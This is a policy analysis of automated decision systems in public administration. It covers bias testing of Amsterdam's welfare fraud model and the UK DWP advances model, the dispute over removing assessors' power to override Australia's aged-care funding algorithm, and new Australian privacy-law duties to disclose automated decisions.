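Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system. Its welfare department developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. It gave journalists the model's code and ran their tests on its data. They published the results in 2025 in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

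The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, which did not include gender, ethnic background or nationality. The city sent any application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The training data came from past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, whereas their normal screening flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

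For the original model, Lighthouse Reports published these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants. This is the same conflict as in the worked example, since the figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants.

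The city chose to measure wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is defensible, but the measure can hide unfairness to a group with few innocent people, because wrongly flagging all of them would still affect only a small share of the group.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

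The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the rest, it did the reverse. Together, these changes weakened the link the model had learned between background and risk. In the repeat test, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city had not tried to help. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. That happened here, but the general claim is too strong, because a more accurate model can reduce several kinds of bias at once.

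From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but they were barely more likely than before to find a problem. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

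Before the pilot ended, the City of Amsterdam stated in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Tests on past applications supported this, but results on live applications did not. An agency should therefore repeat its group tests after launch, even if the system passed them all beforehand.

The pilot's model replaced staff screening completely, so the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to staff, it could have checked whether their decisions showed the same reversal.

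### The UK's benefit-advance model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model on a much larger scale. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to cover the wait for their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. The model scores requests for fraud risk, and an official reviews the high-risk ones and decides whether to pay.

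An earlier internal DWP analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained that analysis under freedom of information law. DWP then published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025.

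DWP compared how often the model flagged each group's requests with how often those flags were right. A flag counted as right if an official refused the advance. In the table, a figure of 1 means the group had the same rate as the comparison group. DWP calls a gap "notable" if the figure is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right |
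|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as the comparison group, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, and DWP advises caution about the figure.

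DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. The disparity for people aged 55 to 65 is especially hard to defend, because the model flagged them nearly three times as often and those flags were correct much less often.

Whether the model is fair to different nationalities depends on the measure. Its flags were about equally reliable for UK and non-UK nationals, so it is fair by that measure. But it flagged non-UK nationals' requests at more than twice the rate of UK nationals' requests. Because the flags were about equally reliable, it must also have wrongly flagged non-UK nationals' requests at more than twice the rate. By the measure Amsterdam chose, this gap is larger than the one that led the city to rebuild its model.

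DWP's method also seems too generous in treating the result for couples as good because both figures were below 1. A flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single claimant. If more than about 21 per cent of the flags on single claimants were right, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of couples' requests than of single people's, even though it flagged couples less often overall.

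DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, but fewer than 70 per cent of those with flagged requests gave usable answers, and DWP does not analyse a characteristic below that threshold. The results therefore do not show whether the model treats people differently by race or sex. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International argued DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

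To guard against human bias, DWP also gives officials requests from a control group and does not tell them a request's risk score or whether the model referred it, according to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. This gives officials less reason to assume fraud. But the test still counts every refusal as correct, so if officials are too quick to refuse some group, the model's flags on that group will look more reliable than they are.

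How much the disparities matter depends on the model's harms and benefits. The median delay for flagged requests that officials approved was one day, which is far less intrusive than a home visit in Amsterdam, though the median reveals little about the longest waits. The benefit is also small. DWP's top official told a parliamentary committee that the model led to about 7,000 refusals and saved less than £5 million over three years (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

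### Developments in the UK during 2026

The model was still in use in April 2026, when Trendall reported that DWP would describe the retraining in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. DWP sent that assessment to the committee in July in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the committee published on 3 September. Anyone citing the 2024–25 group figures as current should check them against that letter first.

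In August the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). After seeing classified information, it was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" and that DWP had effective safeguards. Leaving out nationality, as Amsterdam's model also did, is weak evidence of equal treatment because other information can stand in for it.

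In October an MP asked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and for the results by protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no figures by group and replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This answer seems to depend on a distinction between investigating a claim and having an official review a request for an advance. An Australian framework could prevent such disputes by requiring results by group for any system that selects people for extra checks, whatever the agency calls those checks.

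DWP is testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Whether Australian agencies have published such tests

It is not clear that any Australian federal agency has published error rates by group for an automated decision system. Some may have measured these rates privately. The discrimination rating that the federal AI policy requires is no substitute, because it is an official's estimate and requires no measurement.

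An agency could copy much of the approach used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), including the blind review and the published threshold for a notable gap. It should add the share of innocent people in each group who are flagged, which DWP left out. It would also need to choose its groups to suit Australian law. The Federal Court has distinguished "national origin" from current citizenship, so a gap between citizens and others would not by itself establish racial discrimination, but it would be a good reason to check for a gap by ethnic origin.

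### Whether automation can reduce human bias

People are biased too, so a fair test compares the program with the officials it would replace. The Attorney-General's Department argues that a well-designed system can treat similar cases identically, reduce human bias and leave out irrelevant factors. This is plausible for simple rules, since a program that calculates a payment from income and rent does not use a person's accent or surname.

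There is also some evidence for more complicated decisions. In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have cut the number of defendants in jail by up to 42 per cent without more defendants missing court, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

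Amsterdam's staff were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, so leaving the work to them would not have avoided bias. The reweighted model looked substantially fairer than the staff on past applications, but it also disadvantaged women when the city used it on live ones.

The better argument for automation may be that bias is easier to measure in a program than in officials. An agency can run 10,000 old cases through a program twice, changing only the claimant's age or country of birth, and count how many results differ. Officials can't be tested this way because they would remember the cases and might behave differently during a test. The test detects only direct use of the changed detail, so the agency still needs to compare error rates between groups. Once it finds a fault, it can correct the program for every case at once, whereas retraining thousands of staff is slow and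 may not work. But until somebody runs the test, a biased program affects every case it handles, which can be far more than one biased official decides.

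## Giving staff the power to override the system

An override is a staff member's power to replace the system's result with a different one. It can correct a mistake in one person's case, whereas tests of accuracy and fairness only measure how the system performs across thousands of cases. An override works only if someone looks at the case, notices the mistake and is free to act on it. The main Australian dispute about overrides concerns home care, where the Integrated Assessment Tool has set each older person's funding since 1 November 2025 and assessors cannot change the result.

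### Which cases a person should see

An agency can have staff check every case, only the results that go against the person, only flagged cases, or none. Program A, from the accuracy examples, decides 500,000 claims a year. It refuses 100,000 of them, 20,000 wrongly, and wrongly grants 5,000 others. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and each official has 1,500 hours a year for checking.

| Staff check | Checks a year | Officials needed | Errors they could catch |
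|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 500,000 | 56 | 25,000 |
| Refusals only | 100,000 | 11 | 20,000 |
| Flagged cases (5% of the total) | 25,000 | 3 | Depends on the flags |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For this program, checking refusals covers four-fifths of the errors with a fifth of the work. In Program B, most errors are claims granted that should have been refused, so the same policy would cover only a fifth of them.

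It can also be hard to tell which results are adverse. Someone who needs a high level of home care but is granted a low level has not been refused, so a rule that sends only refusals to an official would miss their case.

Flags are easy to add, but they find only problems that somebody anticipated, such as missing documents or unusual amounts. They would not have found the 985 unlawful cancellations in the Targeted Compliance Framework, because everyone involved thought those results were right. An objection from the person affected, or from a staff member who has met them, is a useful extra flag.

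It may be reasonable for nobody to check individual Medicare rebates, but that is much harder to justify for decisions about care or basic income.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need authority to change the result, both in law and in the software. They also need the underlying evidence, because a person who sees only a score and a recommendation has nothing to check them against. Finally, they need enough time. An official who has to clear 60 cases in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, which isn't long enough to read a medical history.

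Staff must also be able to disagree with the system without suffering for it. If managers treat each override as a mistake to explain, or require a page of reasons to disagree but only one click to agree, most staff will agree. Reviewers must also be willing to doubt the system. *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a short Commonwealth Ombudsman report prompted by one man's complaint, urged agencies to be willing to check automated decisions.

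The override rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully staff check a system's results. If they change 1 per cent of results, the system may be excellent, or they may be approving whatever appears on the screen. An agency can find out by putting cases with known mistakes into the queue and stopping those decisions before they take effect. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 46 and 72 per cent.

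### Whether people catch a system's errors

Medical experiments give some of the clearest evidence that people defer to automated advice. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from about 82 to 45 per cent.

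Training may not stop staff from accepting a system's errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model on six written cases. All had taken a course on using AI. Doctors given sound advice scored about 85 per cent for their diagnoses, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73 per cent.

But officials may not trust a computer more than they trust a colleague. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, since people can defer too much to both.

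The most encouraging evidence comes from real work at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which used a program to score the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they could also base their decisions on the caller's account and the family's records. This somewhat supports giving reviewers the evidence as well as the score.

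Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make matters worse by changing results that were right. Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 60 per cent of those errors, but wrongly change 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct results:

errors after review = 500 × 0.4 + 9,500 × 0.02 = 390

Review has removed 110 errors. If the reviewers wrongly changed 4 per cent of the correct results, there would be 580 errors, more than with no review. Review stops reducing errors once reviewers wrongly change about 3.2 per cent of correct results. For a system that is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, that threshold drops to about 0.6 per cent, so reviewers need to be more careful when the system is more accurate.

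In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. An agency arguing for or against an override therefore needs to know how accurate its staff and its system are. Nobody has published either figure for aged care.

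The calculation also treats all errors alike. An agency might reasonably accept more errors overall if they leave fewer frail people without help.

### How answers become a level of home care

Support at Home, the federal program that pays for help with things like showering, cleaning and nursing, began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act. It has eight ongoing funding levels, which at launch ranged from roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

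An assessor interviews the older person, for up to three hours in a complex case, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The assessor also uses one or more of the tool's 11 clinically validated measures, such as tests of mobility or memory, where relevant. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing around the start of April 2026 that about 24 per cent of assessments happen by phone.

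An algorithm then considers the answers in three layers, as staff guidance from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains:

1. What the person is able to do.
2. How well the person's needs are already being met.
3. "Compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and support.

The output is a Support at Home level, a place in a separate program for people with lower needs, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing help at home. A separate algorithm determines how urgently a person in Support at Home needs help.

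Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose a woman manages at home because her daughter helps her shower every morning, and the daughter is about to move interstate. If none of the fixed answers covers that, the assessor can only write it in the notes. The notes will shape her support plan, which sets out how to spend her funding, but they won't change the amount.

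The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, which is only partly right because the third layer uses regression equations, formulas whose weights are estimated from data. The tool applies these formulas as fixed rules, but they were not derived from the Act. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts reviewed assessment answers and scored the support each person would need. Anyone checking the tool therefore has to ask how good those scores were, as with any system that learns from past judgements.

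### How assessors lost the override

The assessor gathers the answers, and a second person in the same organisation, the "assessment delegate", formally decides the level under section 78 of the Act. The delegate must follow criteria in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the department says those criteria allow no ongoing level except the one the algorithm produces.

Officials told the Senate that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Assessors seem to have learned of this much later. According to HelloCare (2026), they had been told they would be able to use their clinical judgement to depart from the algorithm. The department's talking points for calls to assessment organisations, written on the eve of the new program, describe the change as a "clarified" chapter in a manual due out that day.

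The software still has an override button. Assessors may use it to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life or restorative care, or a place in a residential home, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor use of the button and to raise improper use with assessment organisations "as part of our contract management activities". It promised to be supportive and educational, but a contractor that depends on the department for its income is likely to take this as a warning.

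At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that delegates check that assessors have filled in the tool properly. "The outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor," she said. In her account, the decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

The delegate can check the inputs but can't change the result, so a delegate who thinks the answers are right but the level is wrong still has to sign. The older person also can't complain that the delegate fettered a discretion, as a taxpayer might if the tax office refused to consider special circumstances, because on the department's reading the rules give the delegate no discretion.

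Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt. Both systems lack human judgement, but Robodebt broke the rules for calculating income, whereas the aged care rules appear to require staff to accept the tool's answer. A lawful system of this kind is harder to stop in court, so the remedy has to come mostly from Parliament or the minister.

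### Whether anyone tried it first

*Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition MP David Batt, cites evidence at Senate estimates that the algorithm went into use without a trial. The department tells its staff that the algorithm is based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. Both statements can be true, because the trials that did take place tested other things.

Prototyping began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial, in which assessors used the tool to interview actors playing older people and could override the result. From April 2023, the department ran a three-month national trial that collected 22,002 real assessments. Its main purpose was to gather data for designing the funding levels.

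The department asked the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review those data. The firm mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the system could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker, and Taylor Fry urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

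The firm also found that assessors had used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in under 3 per cent of assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors had rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. There is therefore probably less evidence on dementia than the figure of 22,002 suggests.

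In 2026 the department also cited more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. But no one can tell from the data of a system in use whether the levels were right unless someone independently decides what each person needed. A better trial would have given a few hundred people one level from the algorithm and another from a panel of clinicians who had not seen the algorithm's result, with only the panel's decision taking effect.

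### Consistency against judgement

The department's best argument is that the system the tool replaced was inconsistent. Greg Pugh, another department official, told the Senate that people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but the share was as high as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Some places have older and sicker populations, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by need alone. When money is limited, each generous assessment can also mean a longer wait for someone else.

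Overrides could bring some of that inequality back. In 2019, the economist Alex Albright found that when Kentucky gave judges risk scores with a recommended bail decision, they overruled lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Assessors might likewise make exceptions for people who are articulate or who have a determined son or daughter with them.

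Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds under the old program as a sign that some people had received too much. This is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when no local provider has staff or when they are saving it in case they get sicker.

Assessors and advocates reply that a consistent formula can still be inaccurate. It can give everyone with the same answers the same wrong level. HelloCare reported that the consultant Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's co-designers, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of her working group's intentions. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 incorrect outcomes. Ageing Australia represents care providers, which earn more when clients have higher levels, and its examples, like complaints, cannot be used to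 calculate an error rate.

According to Liao, the tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of cases involving motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. This change is welcome, but people with other fast-moving illnesses will have to wait until their illnesses are added.

The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and went from the third of four levels under the old program to the third of eight under the new one. The couple can't afford to make up the difference, so they expect to give up physiotherapy. An outsider cannot tell from this account whether the new level is wrong. A trained assessor who had met the partner could judge this much better, but could not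 act on that judgement.

The department also argues that assessors still exercise judgement when they fill in the tool. That is true, but it undermines the case for a fixed result. If an assessor believes a person needs level 5 and the tool gives level 4, the assessor can help only by scoring the person's mobility or memory a little lower. The department would then be applying a consistent formula to inconsistent answers, which nobody has to explain in writing. An open override with a recorded reason would be easier to audit.

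### Whether errors in 11 measures compound

Open Forum makes a more technical criticism: each of the 11 validated measures has an error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines them. The simple calculation looks alarming. If each measure is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 11 are right is:

0.95¹¹ = 0.57

That is the chance of getting all 11 measures right only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one measure makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. They probably aren't, because a person who can't hear the assessor over the phone may do badly on several measures at once. The share of assessments without errors would be 95 per cent if all the errors fell on the same people, and 45 per cent if no two errors fell on the same person.

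Most people also do not take all 11. Someone who takes four has an 81 per cent chance that all four are right (0.95⁴), again assuming independence.

More importantly, an error in a measure need not change the funding level. Suppose only one error in five is big enough to change it. Each measure then has a 1 per cent chance of producing a wrong level, and the chance that at least one of 11 measures does so is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹¹). With four measures, it is about 4 per cent. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real one could be much higher or lower. The result depends far more on this figure than on the number of measures.

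Most of these measures give a score rather than a right or wrong answer, so a score that is a little too high on one may offset a score that is a little too low on another. Combining several imperfect measures of the same thing, such as the questions on an exam, usually makes the total more reliable.

So the compounding argument does not show that the tool is inaccurate. A bias that pushes everyone in the same direction is a more serious worry, because it does not cancel out. Open Forum also suggests that the algorithm may systematically set funding lower than experts would have. Comparing its results with those of a blind panel, which the trials did not do, would test for this bias. To measure random error, two assessors could separately interview the same few hundred people, and the department could count how often the two resulting levels differ.

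### What the review figures show

An older person can ask the department to reconsider a level within 28 days of the notice. By around the start of April 2026, the department had registered about 800 requests for review. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24.

Liao gives later figures. There had been 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them:

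| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

The listed outcomes add up to only 541, which leaves 65 unexplained.

The department changed the decision in 132 of the 606 finalised requests (22 per cent). It changed 59 per cent of the 224 that ended with the decision either affirmed or changed. The second figure is high, and it is the better guide to what happens when a reviewer considers a case.

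Neither figure measures the tool's error rate, because the people who ask for a review are not a random sample. The 24 to 132 changed decisions also include mistakes by assessors, since the figures cover all reviewable decisions by assessment organisations. A reviewer who applies the same rules as the delegate would presumably correct the answers and run the algorithm again. If so, a person whose answers were accurate but whose level was unsuitable would lose the review, and the decision would appear in the table as "affirmed".

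According to Batt's page, the 989 requests for review came over five months, which is about 14 times the old monthly rate. If the count ran to early June, the rate is still about 10 times the old one. Some of the increase may come from publicity, or from confusion about a new program with new fees. Under the old system, an assessor could also have settled some of these objections without a formal review. Still, if assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, only a little over 1 per cent of people assessed asked for a review in the first five months.

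### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating automated aged care assessments in April 2026, and the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The Ombudsman's report, released on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results.

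The Ombudsman did not accept the trials as sufficient support, because they involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the levels were clinically right or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The investigation therefore provides strong evidence about how the department ran the system, but almost no evidence about whether the algorithm was accurate.

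The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Robodebt royal commission. The criticism under 17.1 seems fair, since 17.1 called for agencies to publish business rules and algorithms, and the department did not release information about the algorithm until 6 October 2026. The criticism under 17.2 is harsher, because one department could hardly set up an audit body for the whole government.

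The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace the system's result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

A month later, a Senate committee similarly recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes the committee's report as an interim one that called for immediate changes to the law. It says the committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays and pushing people into hospitals or residential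 homes too early.

It is uncertain how much of that harm the tool caused. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool as one cause among several, along with long waits, higher prices and co-payments. The waits also began before assessors lost the override. The National Audit Office reported that in October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days.

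### The override bill and the government's alternative

*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that the Senate passed a bill to restore the override on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. The opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored the bill, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let qualified assessors change a result that is wrong in their clinical judgement. It would also require notices to explain how the department used the tool, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 the right to a new assessment if they believe the algorithm got theirs wrong.

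The bill also needs to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. It does not appear to have passed there by early December 2026. The Change.org petition accuses the government of blocking it in the House.

The Minister for Aged Care, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and add about five months to waiting times. Egan called these claims unsubstantiated. The average gap between neighbouring funding levels is a little under A$10,000 a year, so A$6 billion would pay to raise about 625,000 people by one level for one year, or about 156,000 people for four years. The cost estimate could be right only if assessors used the override on a very large scale. They might do so if they sympathise with nearly everyone they meet. Most changes would probably be upwards, since Aged Care Insite describes the bill as aimed at results that underestimate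 a person's needs. But Rae also said that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". If he is right, an override confined to those people would cost far less.

The government had already let delegates send an assessment back to the assessor to correct errors in the answers. On the day of the Senate vote, Rae promised to consult on letting delegates who disagreed with a result refer the case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then make a different decision. The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

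The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the escalation plan "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail on appeals and what happens when a person's condition changes. Anne Ruston, the opposition senator behind the bill, replied that only legislation would guarantee human review.

Under the government's approach, a small team at the department could apply the same standard across the country and notice when similar cases kept arriving, which would protect the consistency that the tool is meant to provide. But its members would not have met the older person, and they might not keep up with the work. If delegates referred 2 per cent of 200,000 assessments a year, the team would receive 4,000 cases, or about 16 every working day. After seven months under the new program, the department had finalised only 606 reviews. The definition of "exceptional" also matters a great deal, because the formula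 can serve people badly in ordinary ways.

A compromise would let the delegate change the level at once, with a written reason, and have the department re-examine a random sample of the changes afterwards. Older people would get help sooner, and the department would soon notice if an assessment organisation raised 40 per cent of its clients by two levels. The department could limit the cost by allowing one-level changes locally and requiring a second opinion for larger ones.

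Yesil Science points out that an override would not correct the faults in the tool itself. The record of overrides could help the department find them. If delegates kept raising the level assigned to people with early dementia, the department would know which part of the formula to test first. It could also say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, which its officials could not do at the Senate hearing.

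## Telling people that a decision was automated, and why it was made

The older people who asked for a review of their aged care level in early 2026 had no adequate official explanation of how their answers had produced it. The health department did not release information about the algorithm until October. Without such an explanation, a person can say that a result seems wrong but cannot identify the mistake.

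Agencies can disclose four different things, and each is useful to different people.

| Disclosure | Who mainly uses it | What federal agencies must do now | What others have proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public list of automated systems | Journalists, researchers, MPs | No central list exists, but each agency should publish the kinds of decisions it automates | A public register, in Chaney's private member's bill |
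| A plain account of how a system works | Advocates and people about to apply | Publish general information | Plain-language explanations and release of business rules, in recommendation 17.1 |
| Notice to the person affected | That person | Give notice only if a particular Act requires it | Notices explaining the aged care tool, in the Senate's override bill |
| Reasons for the decision | That person and their lawyer | Give reasons on request for many decisions | "Timely, adequate and clear" explanations, which people asked for in the 2024–25 consultation |

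### The Privacy Act duty that starts on 10 December

From 10 December 2026, agencies must describe some of their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The agency has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
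3. The program uses personal information about that person.

A refusal or failure to decide counts as a decision, and so does a decision in the person's favour, according to *Transparency in automated decision-making* (2026), a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke. The program need not use AI. MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* quotes the official explanation of the law, which includes "pre-programmed rule-based processes". The duty therefore covers many simple programs that the federal AI policy does not cover. The OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) states that the duty also applies to old systems if the decision is made on or after 10 December.

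The phrase "substantially and directly related" is the hardest part to apply. The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), which Hamilton Locke quotes, gives two examples involving spreadsheets. In the first, which meets the test, a domestic violence hotline uses a formula to score callers, and the score is a key factor when a staff member decides whom to help first. In the second, a spreadsheet only works out a person's age from their date of birth. This calculation may be directly related to a decision, but it is not substantially related.

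Even a simple calculation may fall under the duty if it settles the claim, as the age calculation does in the earlier example of a payment for anyone over 18. An agency should therefore ask how much the program's output affects the result. In its September guidance, the OAIC summarised the duty as covering programs that "make or inform" significant decisions. The test in the Act is narrower, but the summary is a useful warning to agencies that rely on an official's signature.

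When the duty applies, the privacy policy must state the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds of decisions for which they do something substantially and directly related to making the decision.

These categories can mislead readers. Because a delegate signs off on each aged care funding level, the health department would presumably list those decisions among the ones a program only assists. Most readers would then assume that a person could have chosen a different level, when in fact the delegate cannot change it.

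The duty also requires very little detail. If it had existed in 2016, the welfare department could probably have complied by stating that it used tax office income data to identify debts, without mentioning income averaging.

The duty also does not entitle anyone to a notice about their own case, an explanation of the result or a decision by a human. According to Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026), the OAIC's view is that the information should help people use their rights under other laws, such as discrimination and administrative law. That aim is sensible, but few people will read a privacy policy unless they already suspect that a program was involved in a decision.

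### Whether the draft privacy bill goes further

In 2023 the government agreed with a review of the Privacy Act that people should have a right to ask for meaningful information about how a substantially automated decision was made. The 2024 amendments introduced the privacy policy duty but not that right.

The draft bill that the Attorney-General released on 31 August 2026 does not appear to add it either. None of the six schedule headings in the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) mentions automated decisions. The schedule on access and erasure has one part about what is "technically impossible or infeasible" and another about erasing data on large digital platforms.

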